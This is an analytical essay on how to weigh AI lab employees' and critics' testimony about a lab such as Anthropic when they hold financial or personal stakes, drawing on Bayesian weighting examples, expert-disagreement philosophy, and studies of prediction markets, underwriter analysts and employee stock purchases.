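Leaders also adjust what they say to suit their audience. Job candidates were answering questions about worthless stock while Anthropic was preparing the prospectus for its share offering. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the prospectus played down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The difference may only be one of emphasis, and investors have different questions from recruits. But an employee who hears mostly the version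 meant for staff may overestimate the company's commitment to that version.

A lab whose leaders are biased may still do more good than harm, however. In a separate discussion, a participant said it was relatively common to meet people who believed that Anthropic's leaders misled safety-minded staff to appease them, but that the company still did a great deal of good. These people typically thought that even moderate effort on ordinary safety measures would reduce the risk substantially.

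### Former employees and outside critics

People who leave a lab may still own shares in it. Sacra's estimate of Anthropic's millionaires includes former employees, and the limits on selling shares after the offering apply to them too, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*. A former employee who still holds shares has a financial reason to speak well of the company, so their criticism of it deserves somewhat more weight.

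Moving to a rival can reverse an employee's incentive to think well of their old lab. Those who left OpenAI in protest and joined Anthropic may have given up a good deal, which is some evidence that their concerns were serious. But they now own part of a competitor and work among people who made the same choice. Both give them reasons to keep thinking badly of OpenAI, even if it has improved since they left.

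Some former employees also have a grievance. OpenAI and the three safety researchers it fired each have an equally strong interest in the public believing their own account of the dispute. Former employees may also have signed non-disparagement agreements, which forbid them to criticise the company. The public will hear too little criticism from people bound by such agreements. Carlsmith thought it was bad that Anthropic had once used secret agreements of this kind, which it has since stopped enforcing.

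Critics who never worked at a lab can also have hard feelings. In a discussion of *An update from Good Ventures*, one such critic described "many hard feelings and grievances" towards Open Philanthropy, as well as huge respect for many of its staff, and similar feelings about many people at Anthropic. Critics rarely admit this, and it helps when they do. But the critic's judgement may have caused the hostility, rather than the other way round. The same person believed that an organisation which gets many things right and a few wrong can easily end up doing great harm, and anyone who believed that of an organisation might well resent it.

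The commenter who urged Carlsmith to plan for the influence of his new colleagues said the same applied to AI pessimists, whose friends also tend to agree with them. A writer who has spent years telling an audience that a lab is reckless would lose readers and standing by changing their mind. Some critics openly start from a conclusion. When one proposed a website to persuade people not to work on capabilities at Anthropic, a reader advised having less of a thesis and simply documenting bad things the company had done. That was sensible advice, since readers can use a list of documented incidents even if they distrust whoever compiled it.

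Money can bias outsiders in a lab's favour too. TechCrunch's interviews suggest that much of the giving by Anthropic's staff will go to AI safety research and to groups associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources. Charities are already preparing for these donations. Safety and effective altruist groups employ or fund many of the people best able to assess Anthropic from outside. A commenter on a forum for the movement worried that they might go easy on Anthropic, criticise OpenAI more harshly or design policy proposals to suit Anthropic. An outside researcher who praises Anthropic may therefore, like an employee, have a financial interest in its success.

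An outsider can have a financial stake through a spouse. In an exchange collected in *All of Adam_Scholl's Comments + Replies*, Scholl asked Holden Karnofsky, who was then at Open Philanthropy and married to Anthropic's president, a question much like the one he later asked Carlsmith. Scholl guessed that Karnofsky might be among the ten people who would lose the most money if AI development paused, and found this alarming in someone who could influence national policy. Karnofsky answered that his wife was not planning to sell all her equity, that the decision was hers, and that the shares carried important voting rights. Those voting rights are a reason to hold equity that has nothing to do with wealth. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust that Anthropic set up to help govern it, so a safety-minded shareholder who sells may give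 up some influence over what the company does.

### What a stake does and does not show

Having a stake in the answer is a reason to give someone's word less weight. It is harder to judge how much less, and the size of a shareholding is not enough to go on, because two people with the same shares may respond to them very differently. A listener who dismissed everyone with a motive would have to ignore the employees, most of the former employees and the best-known critics, and would be left with people who know very little.

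Pointing out a speaker's motive also doesn't refute an argument that the listener can check. If an employee makes a claim about the contents of Anthropic's draft bill, anyone with the text can see whether it is true, and the employee's shares are irrelevant. Listeners can likewise judge for themselves the argument that a lab could cause a catastrophe and still lower the total risk. But when the employee says that Amodei would certainly stop training a profitable model if it proved dangerous, the listener has little to rely on except the employee's honesty and judgement, so the shares matter a great deal.

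Checking whether statements are true doesn't catch every bias, because people with a stake in the outcome can mislead by choosing which true things to mention. An employee may describe ten safety tests that went well and forget the one the company skipped, while a critic may remember only the skipped one. So it helps to hear from people with opposing stakes, who have a reason to mention what the others left out.

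A link between stake and opinion also does not prove that the stake produced the opinion. People are more likely to join a lab if they already think well of it, and more likely to become its critics if they already distrust it. Readers can sometimes separate cause from effect by comparing what a person said before and after acquiring the stake. Carlsmith made this easier by publishing many of his main views on AI before he joined Anthropic. He would not promise that nothing he learned there would bring him closer to his colleagues' views, which is reasonable, since he was going partly to learn. If his views do move closer to theirs, readers can ask him which facts or arguments changed his mind, and judge the ones he is free to share.

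## How much weight should a well-informed but interested witness get?

An employee may know far more about a lab than an outside critic and still judge it less accurately because of bias. Statisticians face a similar problem when they combine readings from instruments of different quality, and their usual method gives a rough idea of how much weight to give the employee's testimony.

### Correcting for bias

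Suppose that when someone rates a lab's net impact,

report = truth + bias + noise

The truth is the lab's actual net impact, which is zero if its good and harm are equal. Noise is honest error from knowing too little, and is as likely to push the report up as down. Bias pushes the report in one direction, perhaps because the witness owns shares in the lab or has spent years attacking it.

We can fully correct for a known bias. If a set of scales always reads two kilograms too high, we subtract two from every reading. But a listener can only guess at an employee's bias. They can subtract their best guess, and then have to treat the remaining doubt as extra noise. The usual measure of that doubt is its variance, the square of the standard deviation (roughly, the typical size of an error). Variances of independent errors add, so this doubt increases the variance of the employee's report. The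 best estimate weights each corrected report by 1 divided by its total variance.

Take an invented example. An insider rates a lab at +5. They know it well, so their noise has a variance of only 1. The listener expects employees to overstate by 2, but is unsure of this figure, with a standard deviation of 3 and so a variance of 9. The corrected report is +3, with a total variance of 10. An outsider with no bias but much less information rates the lab at −2, with a variance of 16. If the listener considered every value equally likely before hearing from either (a flat prior), then

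estimate = (3/10 − 2/16) ÷ (1/10 + 1/16) = +1.08

If the standard deviation of the bias rises from 3 to 5, the insider's total variance becomes 26 and the estimate falls to −0.10. The listener has learned nothing new about the lab and still expects the same average bias, but greater uncertainty about that bias changes the verdict from favourable to unfavourable.

The change of sign matters less than it seems to, because neither estimate would justify much confidence. If the errors are normally distributed, the first estimate implies about a 67 per cent chance that the lab does more good than harm, and the second about 49 per cent.

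If the insider in this example knew everything about the lab, their noise would vanish, but the estimate would rise only from +1.08 to +1.20. If the listener instead halved their uncertainty about the insider's bias, from 3 to 1.5, the estimate would double to +2.16. So once a witness is well informed, learning more about their bias helps more than giving them better access. This makes records of what a person believed before joining, like Carlsmith's, more valuable.

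An employee's view should get more weight on some questions than on others, so a single weight for all insider views would be too high in some cases and too low in others. An employee who saw the results of a particular safety test is unlikely to be wrong about whether the lab ran it, and bias has little room to affect the answer. But employees have no real advantage in judging what rivals would have done without the lab, so their possible bias means they should probably get less weight than a neutral outsider on that question.

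Nobody has measured lab employees' bias in a way that gives real numbers for the formula, but people do seem to reason somewhat like this. *Source Credibility in Social Judgment* (Birnbaum and Stegner, 1979) tested mathematical models of credibility in five experiments. Participants valued hypothetical used cars using the book value, estimates from people who had examined the car, or both. These people varied in mechanical skill and were described as friends of the buyer, friends of the seller or neutral. Sources with more expertise had a greater effect on the valuation. A lab employee is in much the same position as a friend of the seller who is also a mechanic.

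But telling listeners about a witness's conflict of interest may not be enough to let them correct for it. Robertson (2011), in *Biased advice*, found that disclosing an adviser's bias improved laypeople's performance when they could also consult an unbiased adviser. Having an unbiased adviser mattered most, and laypeople were poor judges of when they needed one. Someone who knows only that an employee owns shares still has to guess how far to adjust. An independent assessment gives them something to compare the employee's report with.

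### Many witnesses with one bias

Asking more employees reduces random error but not any bias they share. Much of their bias probably is shared, because they own stock in the same company and hear the same explanations from the same leaders.

Suppose twenty insiders give an average rating of +5 and share one bias, again with a standard deviation of 3. Averaging reduces the variance from their individual noise from 1 to 0.05, but the shared bias still contributes 9, so the total variance falls only from 10 to 9.05. If their biases were independent, it would fall to 0.5. An open letter from twenty colleagues may therefore deserve hardly more weight than a letter from one.

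Outsiders can share a bias too. Critics read one another, and many safety researchers depend on the same few funders. Suppose ten outsiders give an average rating of −2. If their errors are independent, the variance of their average is 1.6, and the outsiders easily outweigh the twenty insiders. If they share a bias with a standard deviation of 3, and the listener doesn't know its direction, the variance rises to 10.6 and the combined estimate becomes positive again.

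| Witnesses | Insiders' variance | Outsiders' variance | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One insider, one outsider | 10 | 16 | +1.08 |
| The same, with less certainty about the insider's bias | 26 | 16 | −0.10 |
| Twenty insiders with a shared bias, one outsider | 9.05 | 16 | +1.19 |
| Twenty insiders with separate biases, one outsider | 0.5 | 16 | +2.85 |
| Twenty insiders with a shared bias, ten independent outsiders | 9.05 | 1.6 | −1.25 |
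| Twenty insiders and ten outsiders, each group with its own shared bias | 9.05 | 10.6 | +0.70 |

A listener who corrects for shared bias on only one side will get the wrong answer, and it is tempting to correct only the side they already distrust. Insiders and critics may also share some errors. If both overestimate how quickly rivals would have caught up without the lab, consulting more people from either group will not reveal the mistake.

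### Endorsements and warnings

The formula assumes that an employee's report varies with the truth. Some employees would praise their lab whatever it did, so their praise contains no information about the lab, and subtracting a fixed amount from it can't add any. For these employees it is better to use the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the testimony if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

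Suppose a listener thinks a lab is equally likely to be good or bad. Employees vouch for a good lab with probability 0.95 and for a bad one with probability 0.80, and those who don't vouch for their lab warn against it. An endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19, and raises the probability that the lab is good from 50 to 54 per cent. A warning is four times as likely at a bad lab (0.20 against 0.05), so it raises the probability that the lab is bad from 50 to 80 per cent.

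A warning moves the listener much more than an endorsement does, but warnings are also much rarer, so the two effects balance and the lab isn't treated unfairly. *Calibrate Your Ad Response*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, argues that anyone who expects a car advertisement to make them like the car more is biased, because new information should on average leave an estimate unchanged. Similarly, a listener who becomes a little more confident in the lab each time an employee praises it ought to become less confident when an employee is asked and declines to praise it.

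The 80 per cent figure applies to an employee picked at random, but the public usually hears from employees who choose to speak. In a staff of 1,000, about 50 people would warn against the lab even if it were good, and about 200 if it were bad. Someone would almost certainly be willing to warn in either case, so the existence of one such person is almost no evidence about the lab. The useful evidence is the share of employees who would warn. At these invented rates, about 265 people at a company of Anthropic's size would think badly of it even if it deserved their praise.

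Most people who think badly of their employer never say so in public, so the rate is hard to observe. Suppose one in fifty of these critics speaks out. The good lab then produces one public warning on average and the bad lab four. If the critics decide independently, hearing exactly one warning should make a listener think better of the lab, because a bad lab would probably have produced more. One warning favours the conclusion that the lab is good by about five to one, while four warnings favour the conclusion that it is bad by nearly thirteen to one.

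But if the bad lab frightens its staff so much that only one in two hundred critics speaks out, it also produces one warning on average, and the count is useless. A listener therefore needs to know how easily employees can speak before drawing any conclusion from how few do. An anonymous survey that most staff answered would be far better evidence than a count of resignations.

Neither critics nor supporters decide independently. The philosopher Alvin Goldman's *Experts* (2001) considers how a novice can choose between experts who disagree, and shows when a second expert's agreement adds nothing. The combined evidence from two people who believe a claim is the first person's likelihood ratio multiplied by a second ratio, which compares how likely the second person is to agree with the first if the claim is true and if it is false. If the second person is equally likely to agree either way,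 that ratio is 1 and their agreement adds no evidence. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

In the example, ten employees who judged the lab independently and all endorsed it would raise the probability that it is good to about 85 per cent, but if nine merely repeated the tenth, it would stay at 54 per cent. Another endorsement adds more evidence if the person giving it would have noticed that the others were wrong. Goldman gives two ways this can happen. The second person may have separate evidence, or may have critically examined the first person's reasons and found them sound. A security engineer and an alignment researcher who each vouch for their own team's work provide more evidence together than two researchers who attended the same talk by the chief executive.

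Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is not true in general, and that Goldman's formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. An exception might arise when a listener knows nothing about a lab's head of safety. If several able colleagues defer to that person, their deference is some evidence that the person is reliable. This doesn't justify relying on the number of employees who agree, since they may defer to the person because of rank.

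Goldman lists other evidence that a novice can use, including the experts' arguments and their credentials. A novice who can't follow a technical dispute can still notice that one side answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered. He warns that quick, polished replies are a poor guide. A lab employee may also be unable to answer an objection because the answer is confidential. A more pessimistic reply to Goldman, *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, holds that judging which expert is more reliable won't dependably lead a novice to a better justified view. That may well be right about a lab's net impact, but it seems too pessimistic about narrower questions, such as whether a model passed a test, where a novice can find out who was present.

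### Sincere errors and strategic ones

A 1978 experiment by the psychologists Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken suggests why it is not enough to ask, as listeners often do, whether an insider is honest. *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) describes how participants read about a small town whose main company could either overhaul its waste disposal at once, risking financial trouble, or make gradual changes, risking permanent pollution of a river. The experimenters framed the issue so that participants began with neutral opinions. A lawyer running for mayor then gave a speech in favour of the environment.

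The experimenters varied what participants knew about the lawyer. Some learned that he had been associated with environmental or industrial interests, so they expected his background to have distorted his view of the facts (a knowledge bias). Others learned that he was speaking to company workers, or to environmentalists and businesspeople who depended on tourism, so they expected that he might tell the audience what it wanted to hear (a reporting bias).

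Participants thought the lawyer with an environmental background was sincere when he defended the environment, but they discounted his position anyway. When he defended it to an audience that already agreed, they thought he was insincere and were also unpersuaded. He was more persuasive when he contradicted what they expected from his background or audience.

The distinction matters for lab employees because the two biases have different remedies. An employee who admires the lab's leaders and has heard only their side of a dispute may have a knowledge bias. Promising anonymity won't help, since they will say the same thing in private. An employee who has doubts but fears losing their job has a reporting bias, and may share those doubts if promised anonymity.

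The formula for correcting bias works best for sincere errors, because an employee who expects listeners to subtract 2 can add 4. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied a self-interested expert whose listener understands the expert's motives but can't check the claims. They showed that the expert will in effect report only which of several ranges the truth falls into, and that more information can get through when the two people's interests are closer. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, corrected errors in the proof of the main theorem, but the theorem itself holds.

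An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose a lab's quality lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The listener wants an accurate belief, while the employee wants the listener to believe a figure 0.1 too high. If the listener believed exact figures, the employee would inflate them, so an exact figure isn't credible. But suppose the employee says only "poor", meaning below 0.3, or "good", meaning anything above. On hearing "poor" the listener guesses 0.15, the middle of that range, and on hearing "good" they guess 0.65. If the true quality is exactly 0.3, the employee wants the listener to believe 0.4, which is equally far from both guesses. If it is lower, the employee does better by saying "poor", and if it is higher, by saying "good". The employee therefore has no reason to lie, and the listener learns which range the lab's quality falls in.

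But the listener doesn't learn much, because "good" covers everything from mediocre to superb, while "poor" covers a much narrower range. If the employee wanted the listener's belief to be 0.25 too high, the listener would learn nothing from any statement. An employee who says the lab is doing well overall may be making a similarly vague claim, even when they phrase it precisely.

Two experts with opposing interests can do better. In an experiment, *Information transfer and aggregation in an uninformed committee* (2015), committees of five voted on two public projects whose value to them depended on facts they did not know. Two experts who knew the facts, and whose opposite biases were known to the committee, gave recommendations. The experts did not tell the truth, but the committees decided as if they knew the facts, because members anticipated the biases and allowed for them when interpreting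 the recommendations. This supports the idea that a listener can correct for a known bias, even when the speaker is strategic. Doing so is harder with a frontier lab, because the public does not know the size of anyone's bias and the critics who oppose the lab's employees have usually not seen the same facts.

When listeners can check an insider's evidence, they mainly have to worry about what the insider left out. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* separates the kind of situation that Sobel and Crawford studied from those in which people can withhold information but can't lie about it. An employee who publishes a test result is in the second kind of situation, or close to it. If the lab could easily have published a result and did not, the listener has some reason to suspect that it was bad, though a lab may also have legitimate reasons for secrecy.

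### When a biased adviser is worth hearing

A biased witness is sometimes more useful than a neutral one. In 1985 the political scientist Randall Calvert modelled how a rational decision maker uses imperfect advice, and showed that under certain reasonable circumstances they should prefer sources that lean towards their own view, even if biased advice is no cheaper. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, explains that when an adviser unexpectedly recommends against a proposal they were biased towards, the decision maker learns of a danger that a neutral adviser could not have signalled in the same way.

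The earlier probabilities show how this can happen. Imagine a donor who is 70 per cent confident that a lab is good, will support it unless that confidence falls below 50 per cent, and can ask one person about it. A neutral outsider gives the right answer 60 per cent of the time. If the outsider warns against the lab, the donor's confidence falls only to 61 per cent, so the donor supports the lab whatever the outsider says. A loyal employee vouches for a good lab with probability 0.95 and a bad one with probability 0.80. If the employee warns against the lab, the donor's confidence falls to 37 per cent and they withdraw their support. The employee can therefore change the donor's decision when the outsider can't, even though, with equal numbers of good and bad labs, the employee would be right less often, in 57.5 per cent of cases.

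A habitual critic would be useless to this donor, who would expect the critic's warnings and already agrees with any praise. But someone who is 70 per cent confident that the lab is bad should want to hear from the critic, because the critic's praise would be surprising. Letterie and Swank (1997), in *Learning and signalling by advisor selection*, build on Calvert's model and find that a policy maker learns most from an equally competent adviser who shares their own leaning, but should choose an adviser closer to parliament's view when they need to persuade a sceptical parliament. A lab that wants to convince doubters should likewise send someone they might expect to criticise it.

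This is an argument for listening to friendly witnesses when they criticize the lab. It doesn't justify listening only to friendly witnesses, though people tend to use such advice that way. The employee's testimony is useful to the donor in the example only if the donor is ready to act on a warning. Most of the time, the employee will vouch for the lab and the donor's decision won't change.

Adding another adviser can also change what the first one says. In *The Choice of Political Advisors*, Migrow, Park and Squintani (2025) model a leader who can consult a well-informed but biased adviser, a less informed adviser who shares the leader's aims, or both. As the informed adviser's bias grows, the leader may do best to drop the less informed one, because this keeps the informed one truthful. If the bias grows further, the leader should drop the informed adviser instead. So even in a simple model,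 there is no fixed amount of knowledge that makes up for a given amount of bias.

A listener who expects bias may also reasonably shift their view in the opposite direction from the one the speaker intended. *The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters* (Cohen, Redlawsk and Pierce, 2013) examines why negative information about a political candidate sometimes strengthens voters' support, and describes scenarios in which this happens in a model of rational decision making. The correction formula can give the same result. If a listener expects a hostile critic to understate a lab's value by 6 and the critic rates it at −2, the corrected rating is +4. If a determined critic can find only minor faults, that is evidence in the lab's favor. But if the listener is wrong about the critic's hostility, the correction will turn a fair negative rating into a positive one.

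### Is a warning a statement against interest?

Lab employees who warn that AI is dangerous seem to be speaking against their own interests, which is usually a reason to believe them. Petty, Fleming and colleagues (2002) report that research has consistently found that people trust a source more when its message contradicts what they expected the source to say. However, the predicted effect did not always appear in the earlier experiments Wood reviewed. These experiments measured what persuades people and did not show that speakers who surprise their audience are more often right.

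The rule requires listeners to know which claims serve the speaker's interest, and they disagree about this when the subject is AI. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and said that the company and its rival OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". AP reported that sceptics have seen the companies' talk of danger as part of a push to make their products seem all-powerful, and that Coxon denied his fears were a "marketing stunt".

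In a strong statement of the marketing objection, Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argues that insiders who warn that their products could wipe out humanity mean that their own work is supremely important and demands unprecedented investment. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, argues that such predictions attract press coverage and impress investors. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, also thinks they advertise the technology's power. The doctor Vinay Prasad, in *Is there a ‘10%’ chance AI kills us all*, adds that people who believe AI could kill everyone will more readily believe it can write code or give medical advice, and that fear of AI could help established companies use regulation to force new competitors out of the market.

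Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* rejects the idea that employees' warnings are marketing. Politicians responded to the warnings by calling for hearings and pauses, at a time when the labs needed fast growth to justify their valuations and prepare to sell shares. If the warnings were marketing, they were a massive failure. But the article also points out that speaking out can bring employees podcast appearances, book deals and jobs at campaign groups. A warning can therefore harm the lab and help the speaker, so listeners need to consider the two effects separately.

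The marketing objection is strongest against executives who make general statements about the power of AI, and much weaker against an employee who says that a named lab is careless. Coxon said that AI could end the world, which might impress customers, but also accused their own employer of putting winning the race ahead of safety, which would be hard to use in marketing. The objection also fits poorly with Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, which is that it plays down talk of extinction. A company that thought such talk attracted investors would be unlikely to play it down when selling shares.

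Even when the objection succeeds, it shows only that the company would have issued the same warning whether or not its technology was dangerous. The warning is then no evidence either way, and listeners should go back to what they believed before, not conclude that the danger is invented. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* reports that many left-leaning critics reflexively dismissed the September warnings as an attempt to scare people, and suggests that this fits too easily with what they already assumed. Wood's thesis offers a possible explanation. She predicted that listeners will look for a bias to explain a position very far from their own, even if the speaker seems to have no motive, and extinction is very far from what most people expect.

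Doubt about the speaker's interest can still remove most of a warning's value. Suppose the listener thinks warnings are equally likely to help or hurt the lab. If they hurt it, employees warn with the earlier probabilities of 0.05 at a good lab and 0.20 at a bad one. If they help it, the probabilities are 0.60 and 0.65. A warning then raises the chance that the lab is bad from 50 to only 57 per cent. That is closer to the 52 per cent the listener would reach if warnings were known to help the lab than to the 80 per cent if they were known to hurt it. The reason is that employees warn much more often when warnings help the lab, so hearing a warning also makes it more likely that warnings help.

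A listener can reduce this doubt by looking at what the witness loses by giving the warning. An employee is unlikely to be promoting their lab if they give up unvested shares, name a specific failure and ask for limits that would bind the lab. An executive who describes a general danger and then asks for rules that small competitors can't afford to follow might be promoting theirs.

A warning that requires a personal sacrifice may show that the speaker is sincere, but sincere people can be badly informed. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, thought Coxon well placed to describe how people at the two labs were thinking, but said that some of his other claims were speculative or outside his expertise. Talking Points Memo similarly argued that most insiders who fear extinction know very little about the fields in which they imagine the disaster beginning.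 Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* objected to the assumption that the people who make a technology must know best what it will do. In the formula, a sacrifice reduces the likely bias but not the noise. An employee's resignation can be strong evidence about conduct they witnessed but weak evidence about the probability of human extinction.

Prasad believed that the people issuing the warnings were sincere, but he remained unconvinced because he had heard sincere experts make many medical predictions that failed. Goldman thinks a record of past predictions may be the best evidence available to a novice. In his example, only an expert can now judge a forecast of an eclipse over Santa Fe on a particular day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it was right. An expert who repeatedly passes such tests has earned some trust on questions that the public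 still can't check. The same method could supply the number most needed for the formula, how far people with a stake in an industry tend to err. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38 per cent of the reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. Some of that gap may reflect which drugs the companies chose to study, so it is not a pure measure of bias.

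## How accurate have insiders proved in other industries?

The cancer-drug figures Goldman cites show that drug companies and non-profit sponsors reached different conclusions, but they don't show who was right. To measure how wrong insiders are, researchers need judgements that later events can test. They have found some in software, carmaking, investment banking and spaceflight, where the events were deadlines, sales, share prices, legal violations and accidents. None of these resembles a lab's net impact, so the studies can show how knowledge and bias combine, but not how accurate a lab employee's overall verdict is likely to be.

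### Employees betting on their own company

Some companies run internal prediction markets, in which employees trade securities that pay out if a stated event happens. If a security that pays $1 trades at 70 cents, the traders collectively give the event about a 70 per cent chance. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) analysed three of the largest experiments with such markets. Cowgill was something of an insider himself, having helped to create Google's markets and worked at Google until 2009.

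| | Google | Ford | Koch Industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | April 2005 to September 2007 | May to December 2010 | March 2008 to January 2013 |
| Traders | 1,465 | 902 | 57 |
| Questions | 270 | 149 | 1,345 |
| Main subjects | Demand for products, deadlines, quality | Weekly car sales, appeal of new features | Commodity prices, economic statistics, politics |
| Squared error compared with experts | 27% lower | About 25% lower | 8 to 9% lower |
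| Optimism about the company | Yes, mainly about deadlines | Yes, about new features | None overall |

Employees who traded in these markets, competing for small prizes or a place on a leaderboard, forecast at least as well as the specialists. At Ford, the market's predictions of weekly sales had a squared error (the average of the squared gaps between forecast and outcome) about a quarter smaller than that of the company's expert forecaster over the same period. But the comparison covered only six models over 13 weeks, and a difference of that size could have arisen by chance (p = 0.104). Google's result is statistically much stronger, but the experts there had only set the ranges that traders bet on, and may not have tried as hard as a professional forecaster would.

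Google's traders were also too optimistic, especially about deadlines. The regression estimates imply that projects priced at a 50 per cent chance of finishing on time had a real chance of about 25 per cent. The traders showed no statistically significant optimism about product quality or demand, and were too pessimistic about outside news that affected the company.

These employees made their largest errors about work that they and their colleagues controlled. People working on a project and their friends made about a tenth of the trades on it. The friends were too optimistic. Team members leaned the same way by a similar amount, though that estimate is too imprecise to rule out chance. Neither group's returns differed noticeably from other traders', so whatever they knew about the project gave them no measurable advantage. Google's software engineers overall earned higher returns than other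 staff. Cowgill and Zitzewitz conclude that a larger group of knowledgeable employees, with less professional reason to be biased, offset the optimists.

The same may be true of a lab's safety work. An engineer on another team may forecast whether a safeguard will be ready before a model's release more accurately than the people building the safeguard. But the markets tested only employees' forecasts, not whether employees accurately report what they have already seen, such as the result of a safety test.

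Some of the optimism may have been deliberate. Google displayed the prices on the home page of its internal website, so a team could make its project look healthier by betting on it. But other evidence suggests that traders were sincerely mistaken. The day after Google's share price rose 2 per cent, traders priced good outcomes three or four percentage points higher than usual, and the effect then faded. Newer employees were also more optimistic. Most had come straight from university and may not have realised how often the company missed its targets. Most of Anthropic's staff are recent recruits too, although many presumably have more work experience than Google's new employees did.

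The optimism had disappeared by the end of the period. Traders with poor returns tended to drop out, and those with good records bet against the common errors. This correction depended on each question being settled, usually within a few months, whereas an employee's belief that their lab does more good than harm can go untested for a decade.

Employees at Ford had trouble seeing their products as customers would. They bet on whether focus groups would like proposed features, such as a vacuum cleaner built into the car. The betting prices were about 11 percentage points too high on average, and features with mixed support among staff seem never to have reached the required level of interest. This evidence covers only 48 features over about two weeks.

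Koch's traders, whom the company had picked for their expertise, had no general bias in its favour when forecasting events outside the firm. This is mildly encouraging about how well employees can judge the world beyond their employer. But the traders could look up past values for most of the statistics they forecast, and there is no such record of what rival labs would have done if Anthropic had never existed.

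The size and even the direction of the bias therefore varied with the question, so a listener applying the weighting formula can't subtract one figure from everything an insider says. Employees also influence one another. *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008), an earlier paper on Google's markets, found that people who sat within a few feet of each other traded in strongly similar ways. Endorsements from colleagues at a lab may be no more independent than those trades.

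Even when employees collectively know that something is going wrong, the public may not find out. Google missed its goal of hiring a senior executive for a new project six quarters in a row, as traders in its internal prediction market had expected. A senior executive joked at a company meeting that he was "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing", changed the plan, and made the hire that quarter. Other managers were less receptive. Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior management shut down or restricted a market after it forecast trouble with a project, and one of those projects became a well-known debacle. The managers may have had legitimate reasons, because a market forecast that an important project will fail creates inside information about the company's shares. Google ran no markets on the goals that mattered most to its share price. A lab with publicly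 traded shares would have the same reason to avoid asking its staff the most important questions.

### Analysts whose banks had sold the shares

Google's traders stood to win a small prize. Analysts at investment banks have much more at stake when they recommend shares their own bank has just sold to the public. The lead underwriter, the bank in charge of the sale, examines the company closely beforehand, so its analysts ought to know more about the company than rival analysts do, but their pay depends partly on helping the bank win and keep such clients.

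Michaely and Womack (1999), in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations*, studied 391 American companies that first sold shares to the public in 1990 and 1991. Analysts at the lead underwriters issued 112 recommendations to buy these shares, and analysts at other firms issued 102. Over the next year, the shares that underwriters' analysts recommended did 5.3 per cent worse than shares of similar-sized companies, while those that other analysts recommended did 13.1 per cent better. Adjusting for company size, industry and the timing of the recommendation narrowed the gap from 18.4 to 15.5 percentage points.

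The underwriters' recommendations did worse than everyone else's, which suggests that their bias outweighed their knowledge. Twelve of the 14 largest underwriters gave better advice about companies that other banks had brought to market than about their own clients, so the gap wasn't simply due to a lack of skill. The timing of the advice also suggests that underwriters may have been trying to prop up prices. Shares recommended by their analysts had fallen by an average of 1.6 per cent in the previous 30 trading days, while those recommended by others had risen by 4.1 per cent.

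Michaely and Womack found that a recommendation from a firm other than the underwriter was associated with two-year returns about 30 percentage points higher, while an underwriter's recommendation was associated with no detectable difference. Share prices rose by 2.7 per cent around an underwriter's recommendation and 4.4 per cent around another firm's, though this difference falls just short of conventional statistical significance. Investors therefore seem to have discounted underwriters' recommendations somewhat, but the two-year returns suggest they should have discounted them more.

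The comparison is slightly unfair to the underwriters. Companies expected the bank that sold their shares to keep publishing research about them, while analysts elsewhere could ignore any company they didn't like. The outsiders may therefore have done better partly because they could stay silent. Labs' employees may be in a similar position to the underwriters, since people expect them to have a view of their employer, while an outside researcher can choose which lab to praise. The study also covers only two years of share sales, and returns on newly listed companies vary enormously.

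Michaely and Womack could not fully separate deliberate bias from sincere bias. A company tends to choose the bank that thinks most highly of it, just as people tend to join a lab they already admire. The analysts might also have become attached to companies they had worked with. Michaely and Womack described their findings to 26 finance professionals and asked whether deliberate bias or sincere overvaluation explained them better. Twenty-three chose deliberate bias, including 10 of the 13 investment bankers. The bankers' answers went against their own interest, but the poll can't show what the analysts were thinking when they wrote their recommendations.

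Of the judgements in these studies, the analysts' verdicts are the closest to an opinion on the worth of a whole organisation. They also resemble one kind of insider testimony, the assurances of executives who are about to raise money. But a researcher whose bonus doesn't depend on praising the lab is in a better position than those analysts were.

### Do ordinary employees know how their company is doing?

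Most employees never publish an opinion of their company, but many decide whether to invest in it. Benartzi (2001), in *Excessive Extrapolation and the Allocation of 401(k) Accounts to Company Stock*, studied this decision in American retirement plans, using 1993 data on 136 large companies. Employees put 10.4 per cent of their discretionary contributions into company stock at the companies whose shares had done worst over the previous ten years, and 39.7 per cent at those whose shares had done best. These allocations did not predict the shares' later performance. The employees seem to have expected past success to continue, and to have either lacked useful private knowledge or not used it.

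Babenko and Sen (2016), in *Do Nonexecutive Employees Have Valuable Information?*, reached a more favourable conclusion by studying a different kind of investment. Many American companies have employee stock purchase plans (ESPPs), which let staff buy shares at a discount. Babenko and Sen ranked companies by how much stock lower-level employees bought through these plans. Over the next year, shares in the top quarter of companies did 10 per cent better than shares in the bottom quarter. An earlier version of the study covered 460 companies over ten years, with purchases averaging about $1,630 per employee a year, according to *New Research on ESPPs*, a summary by NCEO, an American centre for research on employee ownership.

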